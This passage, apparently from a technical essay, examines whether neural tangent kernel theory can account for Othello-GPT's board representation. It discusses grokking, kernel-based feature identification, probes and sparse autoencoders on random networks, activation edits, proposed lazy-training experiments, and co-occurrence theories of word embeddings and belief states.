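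Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, claim that a network with attention would need more than 10²⁴ neurons to behave as a kernel machine on MNIST. They argue that attention cubes the condition number (the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest nonzero one) of the inputs' similarity matrix. In their experiments, the distance between the trained network and its infinite-width kernel shrank steadily with width only when the network had no attention.

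Their result has little bearing on Othello-GPT, even though they extend the argument to attention with trainable weights. In their main model, every training image attends to every other training image, whereas Othello-GPT attends to earlier moves in one game. This attention step has no parameters and transforms the images once, before an ordinary two-layer network learns from them. The proof also relies on an upper bound on how far the finite kernel can be from the infinite one. Such a bound can show that a width is large enough, but not that smaller widths fail.

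*The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) computes a tangent kernel for the hidden states of pretrained Pythia language models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. It does this without constructing the enormous matrices involved, which makes the calculation feasible for models far larger than Othello-GPT. However, it describes the models only after pretraining, and no published work appears to follow the kernel of a game-playing transformer or a language model from random initialization through pretraining.

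### Fine-tuning starts from learned features

Kernel theory describes training better when a network has already learned its features. Malladi and co-authors tested it by fine-tuning pretrained language models on 14 language tasks. When they phrased a task as filling in a missing word, fine-tuning often behaved much like a kernel machine. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) claims to prove that the NTK of a pretrained transformer decoder stays stable during fine-tuning if the network is wide enough.

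Both linearize the network around its pretrained parameters instead of random ones, so the fixed features depend on what the network learned in pretraining. If someone fine-tuned Othello-GPT to predict the winner of a game, the fine-tuning could stay entirely within the kernel regime and still use the board state, because the activations already contain directions for "mine" and "yours". A linear probe is a simpler example. It is a linear model on fixed features, and it recovers the board state well because those features come from a trained network.

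The board representation forms during pretraining, which starts from random weights. A kernel that stayed constant during pretraining would therefore be the random network's kernel. The success of kernel descriptions of fine-tuning doesn't show that this kernel would describe pretraining well enough.

### Delayed generalization

In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it can handle new examples, then suddenly improves on them. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, gives a typical example. A network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons learned to add two numbers from 0 to 28 modulo 29, using 70% of the 841 possible pairs. It got every training pair right while its accuracy on the other pairs was still 0%. Around epoch 90, that accuracy jumped to 100%.

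A fixed kernel explains why the score is 0% rather than the roughly 3% expected from guessing. Each number has its own input coordinate, so at initialization and infinite width, the kernel's similarity score for two pairs depends only on whether they share their first number, their second number, both or neither. For the unseen pair 5 + 9, the most similar training pairs have the form 5 + b or a + 9, and none of them has the answer 14. A kernel machine fitted to the training pairs therefore gives 14 one of the lowest scores of all 29 answers. Renaming the numbers wouldn't change such a kernel, so it has no bias toward addition over an arbitrary table of answers.

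Kumar and co-authors proposed in 2023 that grokking is a transition out of the kernel regime. In their account, a network first fits the training data with its initial kernel, which generalizes badly, and only later learns features that suit the task. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) presents evidence against the first stage. It cites Zheng and co-authors, who found in 2024 that the kernel already changes substantially before generalization begins. In its own experiments, the hidden representation and the output layer's use of it both improve while accuracy on new examples is still low. Kumar and co-authors had reported that the kernel's alignment with the labels rose steadily in a polynomial regression task, but in *Two Speeds of Learning* it sometimes also fell.

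The network's early predictions can therefore look like those of a fixed kernel while its actual kernel is already changing. If so, the point in training when accuracy jumps is a poor guide to when a representation starts to form.

### Reading features from a trained kernel

Lin uses the kernel of the trained network to search for its features. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the trained network's NTK on N inputs, which gives one N × N kernel matrix for every pair of outputs.
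2. Keep the matrix for a single output, or combine them all into one large matrix. Using only one layer's parameters in step 1 gives a separate kernel for that layer.
3. Sort the matrix's eigenvectors by eigenvalue and look for a steep drop, which Lin calls a cliff. The eigenvectors before the drop are the candidate features.
4. If the true features are known, compare their values across the dataset with the eigenvectors.

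An eigenvector of an N × N kernel matrix has one entry per input, so, like a feature, it is a function on the dataset. The method assumes that kernel regression with the trained kernel approximates the network. If it does, the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues contain most of the information about how the network computes its outputs. Lin notes that researchers have confirmed this assumption in some cases but don't know in general when it holds.

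Suppose D5 is "mine" in the first two of four Othello positions and "yours" in the last two, and the kernel gives each position similarity 3 to itself, 2 to the position with the same label on D5, and 0 to the other two. The eigenvalues are 5, 5, 1 and 1, with a sharp drop after the second. The first two eigenvectors can be (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), the second of which is the label of D5. But because their eigenvalues are equal, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are just as valid. The drop identifies a space that contains the label, but picking out the label within that space requires something else.

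Lin first tested the method on a toy model that compresses 50 features into 10 or 40 hidden neurons and then reconstructs them. The kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the features that the model reconstructed, and again after all 50. The leading eigenvectors matched the features almost one to one, but only after Lin changed how heavily the kernel weights each feature's importance. With the theory's recommended weighting, they showed mainly the most important features. The test is also easy because every feature has its own output, whereas Othello-GPT has no output for the colour of a disc.

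The trained modular-addition network had two cliffs of 56 eigenvectors each. Lin found that the first group contains waves in each number separately, such as cos(2πka/29), where a is the first number and k is a whole number. The second group approximately contains waves in the sum and the difference of the two numbers. To separate the waves, Lin rotated the eigenvectors within each group so that they varied as smoothly as possible from one number to the next. Choosing this rotation requires knowing in advance that the numbers form a circle.

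The first cliff was present before training, and Lin suggests that one could perhaps have predicted the network's use of waves from its initial kernel. This seems doubtful. There are 28 independent functions of the first number that average to zero and 28 of the second, 56 in all. The first group is therefore the space spanned by these functions, which would be the same for any table of answers, and waves are one of many ways to describe it.

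The second cliff is much more informative. Functions that depend jointly on both numbers span 784 dimensions, and the trained kernel singles out the 56 dimensions spanned by functions of only the sum or only the difference. This cliff was absent at initialization and appeared when accuracy on new pairs jumped. But the eigenvectors had begun to line up with the waves well before that and changed smoothly throughout, so the sudden change was in their eigenvalues. In this small case, the features that made generalization possible came from training, while the random kernel supplied generic functions of the inputs.

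Lin names Othello-GPT as a possible later target. The method would probably need a less compute-intensive approximation of the kernel to work there. It would also need a substitute for the circle. Using the known board labels to find the right rotation would amount to training a probe.

### Why the final kernel nearly always fits

A short calculation shows why a trained network's own kernel should describe it well. Suppose that multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the output by c^k, as in a ReLU network with k layers and no biases. Then f(x) = ∇f(x)·θ / k. Suppose also that the loss is half the squared error plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² on the size of the parameters, and that training runs until the gradient is zero. The parameters are then a weighted sum of the gradients at the training examples, θ = (1/λ) Σ eᵢ ∇f(xᵢ), where eᵢ is the remaining error on example i. Combining the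 two equations gives

f(x) = (1/(kλ)) Σ eᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where K is the NTK at the end of training. Such a network is exactly a kernel machine, whatever features it has learned and however it learned them. Transformers don't meet the conditions exactly, since they usually contain normalization steps, but the lesson carries over. A good fit between a network and its final kernel doesn't explain how the kernel acquired its features. The method in the previous section likewise describes features that already exist, although computing the kernel at successive stages of training can show when they appear.

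### Recursive feature machines

A recursive feature machine learns its kernel without any neural network. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and co-authors proposed the following procedure:

1. Choose a kernel that depends on the distance between two inputs, with every coordinate counting equally.
2. Fit a kernel machine f to the training data.
3. At each training input, compute the gradient g of f with respect to the input's coordinates. Average the outer products ggᵀ over the training set to get a matrix M.
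4. Replace the squared distance between x and x′ with (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′), and return to step 2.

Suppose the first fit gives f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂. The gradient is (3, 1) everywhere, so M has the rows (9, 3) and (3, 1). A unit step along x₁ now has a squared length of 9, and one along x₂ has a squared length of 1. A step of (1, −3), which leaves f unchanged, has length zero. In the next round, the kernel treats inputs that differ only in this way as identical, so training on one changes the predictions for both by the same amount.

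Mallinar and co-authors applied this to modular arithmetic in 2024. The kernel machine fitted its training data perfectly in every round, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero for several rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. By then, the entry in M for any two numbers depended only on the difference between them. The kernel no longer treated all numbers alike, because the training answers had shaped M through the gradients. Grokking can evidently occur without a neural network or gradient descent on its weights, as long as the kernel can change.

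This comes closer to an explanation than Lin's method, because it produces features that weren't there at the start. But M is a single linear transformation of the raw input. On Othello, it could make certain combinations of moves count more, but the kernel machine would still predict directly from the moves, with no intermediate board for later steps to use or for a researcher to edit. Radhakrishnan and co-authors also propose that each layer of an ordinary network comes to weight its inputs by the same kind of averaged gradient product. That would extend the idea to hidden layers, but their evidence is mainly a correlation measured in trained networks.

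### Kernels derived from feature-learning limits

Under muP, the kernel keeps changing even at infinite width, but it follows a predictable course that depends on the architecture, the data and the learning rate. Bordelon and Pehlevan's 2022 field theory gives equations for this course. In 2025, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan derived the final kernel of networks trained with weight decay, and a similar one for Bayesian networks. These adaptive kernels, which depend on the training data and its labels, had lower test loss than the corresponding fixed kernels on standard datasets.

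Adaptive kernels of this kind could explain how a representation arises, because the theory calculates them from the initial distribution of weights and the training data, without using measurements from a trained network. The accuracy of a regularized linear probe depends only on the similarities between a layer's activations, so a theory that predicted those similarities for a network trained on Othello would also predict how accurately such a probe recovers the board state.

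The obstacle is the size of the calculation, because the equations for training need an entry for every pair of examples at every pair of times. With 1,000 positions and 100 steps, this is already ten billion entries per layer, and Othello-GPT's training data contains more than a billion positions. Nobody appears to have calculated an adaptive kernel for Othello or any other state-tracking task, or to have tried a recursive feature machine or Lin's decomposition on one. The nearest case is modular addition, which is a single step of a counter that wraps round.

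## What probes and interventions would find in a network with fixed features

Researchers used probes to find Othello-GPT's board representation and edited activations to test it. Their results count against a fixed kernel only if the same tests would give different results in a network that kept its random features. Some of these tests might give the same results in such a network.

### A linear probe on random features is a kernel machine

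Take a hidden layer of random neurons and fit a linear probe to labelled positions. If the layer is wide enough, many probes match all the labels, and we can choose the one with the smallest weights. Its prediction for a new position x is

g(x) = K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ y

where y lists the labels and K(x, x′) is the product of a neuron's activations on x and x′, averaged over the layer. This is the kernel-regression formula again. As the layer widens, K approaches the kernel of the Gaussian-process limit. With a suitable nonlinearity and enough examples, the probe can then learn almost any function of the input.

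In the disc-colour example from the section on board states, a linear probe couldn't compute a disc's colour from m (whose disc it is) and p (whose turn it is), because the colour is their product. It can if a hidden layer contains the neurons max(0, m + p) and max(0, −m − p). Their sum is 2 when m and p agree and 0 when they differ, so subtracting 1 gives m × p. A wide random layer contains many neurons close to these two, so a linear probe can recover the colour even though the layer is untrained.

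Decodability alone therefore doesn't refute a kernel theory. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg similarly warn that vectors counting how often words occur together have so many dimensions that some linear projection almost certainly matches any world model of moderate size. Their random-function control follows Hewitt and Liang's 2019 work on control tasks for probes.

A more informative test measures how much a probe gains over an untrained network of the same width and how many labelled examples it needs. If a property is the product of some of 60 fair bits, as in the parity example, and the untrained network is fully connected, the earlier bound on fixed features limits what a probe can do.

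| Bits in the product | Number of such products | Most variance captured with 512 random neurons, on average | Fewest examples to capture half the variance, at any width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,770 | 29% | 885 |
| 3 | 34,220 | 1.5% | 17,110 |
| 4 | 487,635 | 0.1% | 243,818 |
| 5 | 5,461,512 | 0.01% | 2,730,756 |

If training had produced a direction along which the activations' projection equals the product, 513 independent examples would be enough to fit a linear probe on 512 activations exactly, no matter how many bits the product contained.

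A probe can barely detect a three-bit product in 512 random neurons, but it might recover one from 100,000. Li and colleagues ran their random-network baseline at a width of 512, while NTK theory describes much wider networks. Their baseline may therefore understate how well a probe could read the board from a very wide network that had learned no features.

The Othello work also had many labelled examples. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games for their probes, which converged after about 100,000 training samples. That is far more than 513, although gradient descent on a probe uses examples less efficiently than solving the equations exactly. Plotting probe accuracy against the number of examples, for both the trained and the untrained network, would be more useful than reporting a single final accuracy.

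In the kernel regime, training moves the network's random activations only slightly, mainly along the readout vectors. A probe for disc colours should therefore do about as well after training as before, apart from any gain from information in the predicted moves. Researchers could estimate that gain by training another probe on the untrained activations together with the trained network's 60 outputs. If a probe on the trained layer did much better than this control, that would be good evidence that the features had changed.

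A small gain is harder to interpret because the wrong labels can hide a representation. With black and white labels, Li and colleagues' linear probes misclassified about 24% of tiles in the network trained on championship games and 27% to 29% in the untrained one. This comparison alone would make the trained network's features look almost random, but nonlinear probes on the same network misclassified only about 10% of tiles in the middle layers.

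### How much untrained networks can do

Random features can be useful in language tasks. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) used random weights to combine the vectors of a sentence's words into one vector of 4,096 numbers. They trained only a simple classifier on top for each of ten tasks, such as judging sentiment and recognizing paraphrases. With the best random encoder chosen for each task, the average score was 1.7 points below that of InferSent, an encoder trained on a large annotated dataset, and 0.4 points above that of SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train but used older word vectors.

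Some of this success came from using more dimensions. Pooling the original 300-dimensional word vectors gave 81.5% accuracy at classifying questions by type, and randomly projecting them into 4,096 dimensions before pooling raised this to 88.8%. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend comparing an encoder with a random one of the same dimension. Their word vectors were already trained, so the experiment shows that random layers can make existing information easier to use, which is much easier than working out an Othello board from arbitrary tokens.

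Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, came closer to the Othello setting. They froze a transformer's two hidden layers, each with 1,024 activations, at their random values and trained only the token vectors, position vectors and output weights. They also tried training the output weights alone. The table gives the median test accuracy in percent over ten runs.

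| Task | Output weights only | Input vectors and output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 0.4 | 100 |
| Finding the value paired with a marker in a list | 17.7 | 100 |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 27.3 | 100 |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 92.3 | 100 |

The networks in the right-hand column learn features even though their hidden weights are frozen, so their results don't show that random features are enough for these tasks. Training the input vectors changes what reaches the frozen layers, so every hidden neuron can come to compute a different function of the tokens. In modular addition, the trained vectors formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks.

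The middle column shows the case with truly fixed features, which amounts to a linear probe on a random transformer. For modular addition, this probe fitted 47.9% of the training pairs but did no better than chance (about 0.5%) on new ones. The 92.3% for brackets may come from a shortcut that fully trained networks of the same width also found, since their median was 92.3% too.

These results are evidence against fixed last-layer features, but not against the full NTK, which also includes the linearized training of the input vectors and hidden layers. A random network with learned inputs is still limited, however. Zhong and Andreas trained the input and output vectors of frozen networks to imitate small random transformers, and the error rose sharply as the targets grew from 12 to 32 dimensions. A 64-tile board may need more dimensions than a frozen network of Othello-GPT's size can handle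 when only those vectors are trained.

Even the arrangement of a probe's weights can be misleading. Li and colleagues plotted the weights for each Othello tile and joined neighbouring tiles with lines. The trained networks gave a fairly clear grid, but the untrained network also gave a jumbled one. Its token vectors contained no information about which tiles were neighbours, so the pattern must have come from the games and labels used to fit the probes.

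### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders look for features without using labels, but they may still find structure that isn't there. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original models, on the same models before training, and on copies with newly randomized weights. For each autoencoder, a separate language model described 100 features from examples of text that activated them, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in other examples activated the feature.

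In the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and randomized networks, so a convincing description of a feature doesn't show that training created it. The gap was wider in small models such as the 70-million-parameter Pythia. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, and the scores fell nearly to chance. The random networks' features were therefore probably real, but they depended on consistent word vectors at the input. They tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas the trained models' features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

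Board games give a very different result. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the sixth layer of the original Othello-GPT, a chess model and randomized copies of both. Their coverage score is the average F1 score of the autoencoder features that best detect each piece on each square. Their reconstruction score measures how well the features that are at least 95% precise on 1,000 games recover the boards in another 1,000.

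| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Karvonen and colleagues used only activations from just before White's move, so "mine" always meant white and "yours" always meant black. A linear representation in the random network therefore can't have been missed because of the labels, as might have happened in Li and colleagues' baseline. The coverage of 0.27 is also low, since a feature that is always active gets an F1 score of 0.38 if a disc of a given colour is on a tile in 23.5% of positions.

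The reconstruction scores may exaggerate the difference, because a feature that is right 90% of the time receives no credit. A linear probe trained on the random network with "mine" and "yours" labels would measure partial information better. The comparison is still the most direct evidence here that Othello-GPT's board features came from training. Heap and colleagues suggest that language behaves differently because many of its concepts are rare and closely tied to particular words, whereas useful board-game concepts may be neither.

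An autoencoder can also score well when part of it stays random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary autoencoders on trained language models with versions in which they froze or restricted some of the weights. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a benchmark for editing facts, while the ordinary ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Editing results therefore need to be compared with a random baseline, as probing results do.

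Korznikov and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may themselves train lazily, since their feature vectors stay near their starting directions. One of their restricted versions required each vector to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Such a vector can still have a component of 0.6 in a new direction, which leaves considerable room for learning. Two random directions in a layer with thousands of dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only a few hundredths, so a component of 0.6 is a strong signal.

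### Editing the last hidden layer

The kernel theory also has consequences for interventions. What follows is reasoning from the theory, not a reported experiment.

Let h(x) be the last hidden layer's activations, and let vₖ be the readout vector for move k, so the move's score is fₖ(x) = vₖ·h(x)/√n. If someone adds α times a probe direction d to the activations, the score becomes

fₖ(x) + α vₖ·d/√n

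The added term doesn't depend on x, so the edit raises or lowers the score of move k by the same amount on every board.

The rules of Othello require something else. Suppose that in a row of four tiles, A and D are empty and B and C hold discs. No other line makes A legal, so a player can move there only if B is "yours" and C is "mine". Let the correct score for A be 1 if the move is legal and 0 if it isn't. The edit changes C from "yours" to "mine".

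| Disc on B | Score of A before the edit | Correct score afterwards | Score after adding ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yours | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Mine | 0 | 0 | ½ |

No constant gives the right answer in both cases. If the cases are equally common, adding ½ gives the smallest squared error.

We can also calculate the constant a probe would supply. The smallest-weight probe is a weighted sum of the activations at its training positions, d = Σ aᵢ h(xᵢ), so the score of move k changes by α Σ aᵢ fₖ(xᵢ). With strong regularization, the coefficients aᵢ are proportional to the labels, +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". The edit then shifts the score in proportion to move k's total score on the "mine" boards minus its total on the "yours" boards. This pushes the predictions towards what is typical when the disc is "mine", which could reduce benchmark errors even though the shift does not depend on the other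 discs.

However, this calculation applies to any network whose outputs are weighted sums of its last hidden layer, including Othello-GPT, apart from a normalization step. Edits to the last layer therefore can't distinguish a kernel machine from a network that has learned features. The successful edits to Othello-GPT started in earlier layers, so later layers combined the altered disc with the rest of the board.

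### Editing a middle layer

In the kernel regime, the later layers keep almost all of their initial weights. If h′ is the edited activation vector in a middle layer, the output is approximately

F₀(h′) + ∇F₀(h′)·Δθ

Here F₀ is the function that the later layers computed before training, and Δθ is the small change in their parameters. F₀ is random, so its response to the edit is unrelated to Othello. But the second term depends on training, and acts like another kernel machine, comparing h′ with the activations from the training positions.

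So training may have some influence on the edit. If h′ were close to the activations of real positions with the altered disc, the second term would favour the moves that are legal in those positions. But there is no particular reason to expect a random network to use disc colours as its intermediate steps.

Suppose the colours of B and C are each a product of three input bits, with no bits in common. The legality of A then depends partly on the product of the two colours, which is a product of all six bits. Later layers could calculate this product by multiplying pairs of features from the middle layer. But there are ten ways to divide six bits into two groups of three, and a kernel machine whose kernel treats all bits alike would spread the calculation equally over all ten. Only one of the ten matches B and C. An edit to the colour of C changes only that one, so it would produce at most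 a tenth of the required change in the product.

A network can therefore predict correctly and have a linearly decodable board, even though editing that board does little to change the predictions as it should. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, about 0.1 errors per position remained after the edits, which suggests that later layers calculate legal moves from the encoded discs.

The argument could fail for Othello because disc colours aren't products of fair bits. Regularities in the games or the structure of attention might make a random network's similarities follow the board more closely than in this example. A finite network's later layers might learn enough to respond correctly. A failed edit wouldn't prove that the later layers were random, because attention can restore the original disc from unedited activations at earlier moves, as Li and colleagues observed.

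### Training the same network in the kernel regime

A direct experiment would be to train Othello-GPT twice on the same games, once normally and once with its features held nearly fixed. For the second run, researchers could use Chizat and colleagues' output scaling, which subtracts the network's initial output and multiplies the remainder by a large constant α. With plain gradient descent, they would also divide the learning rate by α², so that the outputs changed at a normal speed while the weights hardly moved.

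Squared error would be a safer loss than cross-entropy, because some outputs keep growing under cross-entropy. With squared error, the best score for each move is its probability, such as 0.1 if ten moves are equally likely. Both runs should use the same loss and optimizer.

Before looking for a board, the researchers would have to confirm that the second run really was lazy. They could compare its empirical NTK at the start and end, including the overall scale, and check its outputs against those of the linearized network. If either check failed, they would need a larger α. They could then measure three things in both networks:

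- how often the most probable move is illegal
- how accurately linear probes identify "mine", "yours" and empty tiles at each layer, for different numbers of labelled positions, compared with an untrained copy of the same width
- how well the predictions match the altered board after an edit to a single middle layer, on reachable and unreachable positions

The single-layer edits matter because Li et al. and Nanda et al. edited several layers in succession, including late ones. In a kernel-regime network, editing the last layer would contribute the constant shift described above. Researchers should therefore also check whether an edit's effect on a move's score depends on the other discs in the right way.

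Nanda and colleagues' direction for newly flipped discs provides another test. They subtracted this direction for a disc that the latest move had captured. Measured against the board without that flip, the network then made 0.486 errors on average, compared with 1.686 without the edit. There is no obvious reason why a random network would use a flip as an intermediate result in this way.

The possible results would have quite different implications:

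| Legal moves | Probe gain over untrained copy | Middle-layer edits | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often wrong | None | Fail | This kernel can't learn the task from these games |
| Nearly always right | None | Fail | Good predictions don't require a learned board representation |
| Nearly always right | Large | Succeed | A fixed kernel can support a world representation after all |

The first result would be the hardest to interpret. A lazy Othello-GPT might fail only because training was too slow in some directions, as probably happened with Chizat and colleagues' image networks. A fair comparison would stop the normal network early, when it made as many illegal predictions as the lazy one. If researchers could then read and edit a board in the normal network but not in the lazy one, accuracy alone couldn't explain the difference.

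A series of runs with different values of α would be better still. If, at equal accuracy, the probe gain and the success of edits fell steadily as the kernel moved less, that would be strong evidence that changes in the features produce the board representation. The runs should also cover several widths, because a lazy network with 512 activations per layer follows its own finite-width kernel, which may differ a lot from the infinite-width one.

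Another experiment could train only the input vectors and output weights, as Zhong and Andreas did, and leave the layers between them random. If probes found the board in those layers, a theory of Othello-GPT's representation might need to explain only how the network learns to encode its moves so that random layers can compute the board from them.

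## Whether any theory predicts which representation forms

A theory in which features can change still has to explain why they come to match the domain. In the August 2023 discussion, one participant argued that a general theory of deep learning would have to connect neural networks to the real world, and doubted that the NTK could help much with this. Furman agreed. He thought the most striking result of interpretability research was that the structure inside trained models so often corresponds to the structure of the process that generated their data, and he was suspicious of any general theory that didn't address this.

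The participant who had proposed the NTK as a baseline thought theorists could treat the two problems separately, first describing mathematically which solutions gradient descent finds and then working out how those solutions relate to the world. Several groups have since tried to derive particular representations from the data.

### Solving word embeddings from word counts

Theorists can now calculate one kind of learned representation, the word embedding, almost directly from the training text. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced Word2Vec's loss with a polynomial that approximates it when the embeddings are small. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and let Pᵢⱼ be the frequency with which words i and j appear close together. Training then pushes the inner product of the two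 words' embeddings towards

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

This is 0 for words that co-occur as often as chance predicts, 1 for words that co-occur three times as often, and −2 for words that never co-occur.

Embeddings with d numbers each usually can't match the whole matrix M. The best match uses the d eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues λ, each multiplied by √λ, so every word gets one coordinate per eigenvector. If the embeddings start very small and random, gradient descent learns the eigenvectors one after another. Each reaches half its final variance after about (1/λ) ln(λ/s²) units of time, where s² is its initial variance. With s² = 0.0001, this takes 2.6 units for λ = 4 and 9.2 for λ = 1.

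On 2 billion words of Wikipedia, Word2Vec solved 68.0% of a standard set of analogies, and the version with the approximate loss solved 65.1%. Calculating the eigenvectors of M directly, with no network, gave 66.3%. An older method, which factorizes log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ) instead, solved only 8.4%, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity for words that never co-occur, and these pairs dominate the fit. The theory requires a particular weighting of word pairs, and each word must have the same embedding as a central word and as a neighbour. The similar scores suggest that these simplifications reduce accuracy only slightly.

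### Why months form a circle

Language models represent the months in a circle and historical years along a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) attributes both shapes to a symmetry in the text. For example, how often two months co-occur depends mainly on the interval between them.

The four seasons make a small enough example to check by hand. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones:

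| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the previous one shifted by one place, which makes the matrix circulant. Multiplying it by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), so (1, 0, −1, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8, and so is (0, 1, 0, −1). The other two eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 2.2, and (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2.

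One eigenvector has the same value for every season, so subtracting the average embedding removes it. After scaling each remaining eigenvector to length one and multiplying it by √λ, the two largest coordinates are (0.63, 0) for winter, (0, 0.63) for spring, (−0.63, 0) for summer and (0, −0.63) for autumn. These points lie on a circle in the order of the seasons, although the calculation used only how often pairs of words co-occur. The third coordinate alternates between 0.22 and −0.22, which places the seasons alternately slightly above and below the plane of the circle.

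The eigenvectors of any circulant matrix are waves, so the twelve months form evenly spaced points on a circle, with faster waves adding ripples. A sequence of years has a beginning and an end, so its waves don't close into a loop, and the years lie in order along an open curve. These predictions matched the shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. The theory correctly predicted the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute size. The curve for years also has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that those years break the symmetry.

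The circle survived even when the researchers set all co-occurrences between months to their chance level. Many other words are seasonal ("ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August"), so the months' co-occurrences with the rest of the vocabulary still reflect their order. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months restored the circle, but adding the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not.

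Other work applies the same method to different kinds of concepts. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* starts from a tree of categories and assumes that co-occurrence depends on distance in the tree. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to a simplified model of next-token prediction, in which concepts emerge as principal components of the training statistics.

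### Whether a kernel would find the same circle

The circle of months in Word2Vec's hidden layer requires feature learning, because the embeddings start out random and training has to align them with the eigenvectors of M. In the kernel regime they would stay unrelated, as in Yang and Hu's Word2Vec experiment. The spectrum of the initial NTK can't give the order of the months either, because that kernel has the same value for every pair of different words.

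However, a kernel machine could produce the circle in its outputs. Suppose it has one output for each neighbouring word and learns to predict M. For the input "winter", its outputs would be the winter row of the matrix above. Principal component analysis of the four rows gives the same eigenvectors, multiplied by λ instead of √λ, so the seasons again form a circle. A researcher would need to check whether the circle was in a hidden layer or only in the outputs before counting it against kernel theory.

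The direct calculation shows that eigenvectors alone can predict which representation forms, provided they come from a similarity matrix measured on the data. Recursive feature machines also derive their similarities from the data, but in a different way.

Co-occurrence could plausibly give a map of the Othello board, because the names of nearby tiles should tend to appear close together in the transcripts. Co-occurrences between the names of American states similarly gave embeddings whose leading components vary smoothly across the country. But this theory gives each name one fixed vector, so its map of the tiles can't represent the colours of the discs, which change during a game.

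Pairwise statistics can also miss a rule completely. If bits take the values ±1 and one bit is the product of two independent fair bits, every pair of the three is independent, so M is zero for all of them. Pairwise statistics capture some of the dependence when the bits are less evenly balanced or have their own effects on co-occurrence, but the signal is weak. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), each word has a set of binary attributes, such as singular or plural, and the eigenvector for a product of several attributes has an eigenvalue proportional to the product of their strengths. If each strength is 0.1, every additional attribute makes the eigenvalue ten times smaller, so an embedding of limited size will leave out products of many attributes.

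### Tracking beliefs about a hidden state

A second theory asks what a model must know in order to predict well. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generate sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a process moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens, so the best it can do is keep a probability for each hidden state, called a belief, and update it by Bayes' rule. If η is the current belief and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the matrix of probabilities for moving from one state to another while emitting token x, the new belief is

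η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

One of their example processes emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its hidden states are the three positions in this cycle. An observer that doesn't know where the sequence started updates its belief about the current state as follows.

| Tokens seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Probability that the next token is 0 |
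|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the token after it. After the sequence 0, 1, the second token ahead is certain to be 0. After 1, 0, it is 0 with probability 1/4. A model that merged the two beliefs would predict the next token just as well but would lack information it needs to predict the one after.

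Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two such processes and fitted linear maps from the activations to the correct beliefs. In the first process, called Mess3, the beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. The map recovered this pattern from 64 activations with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 in the triangle's coordinates. The pattern emerged gradually during training as the error fell. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every point to the centre.

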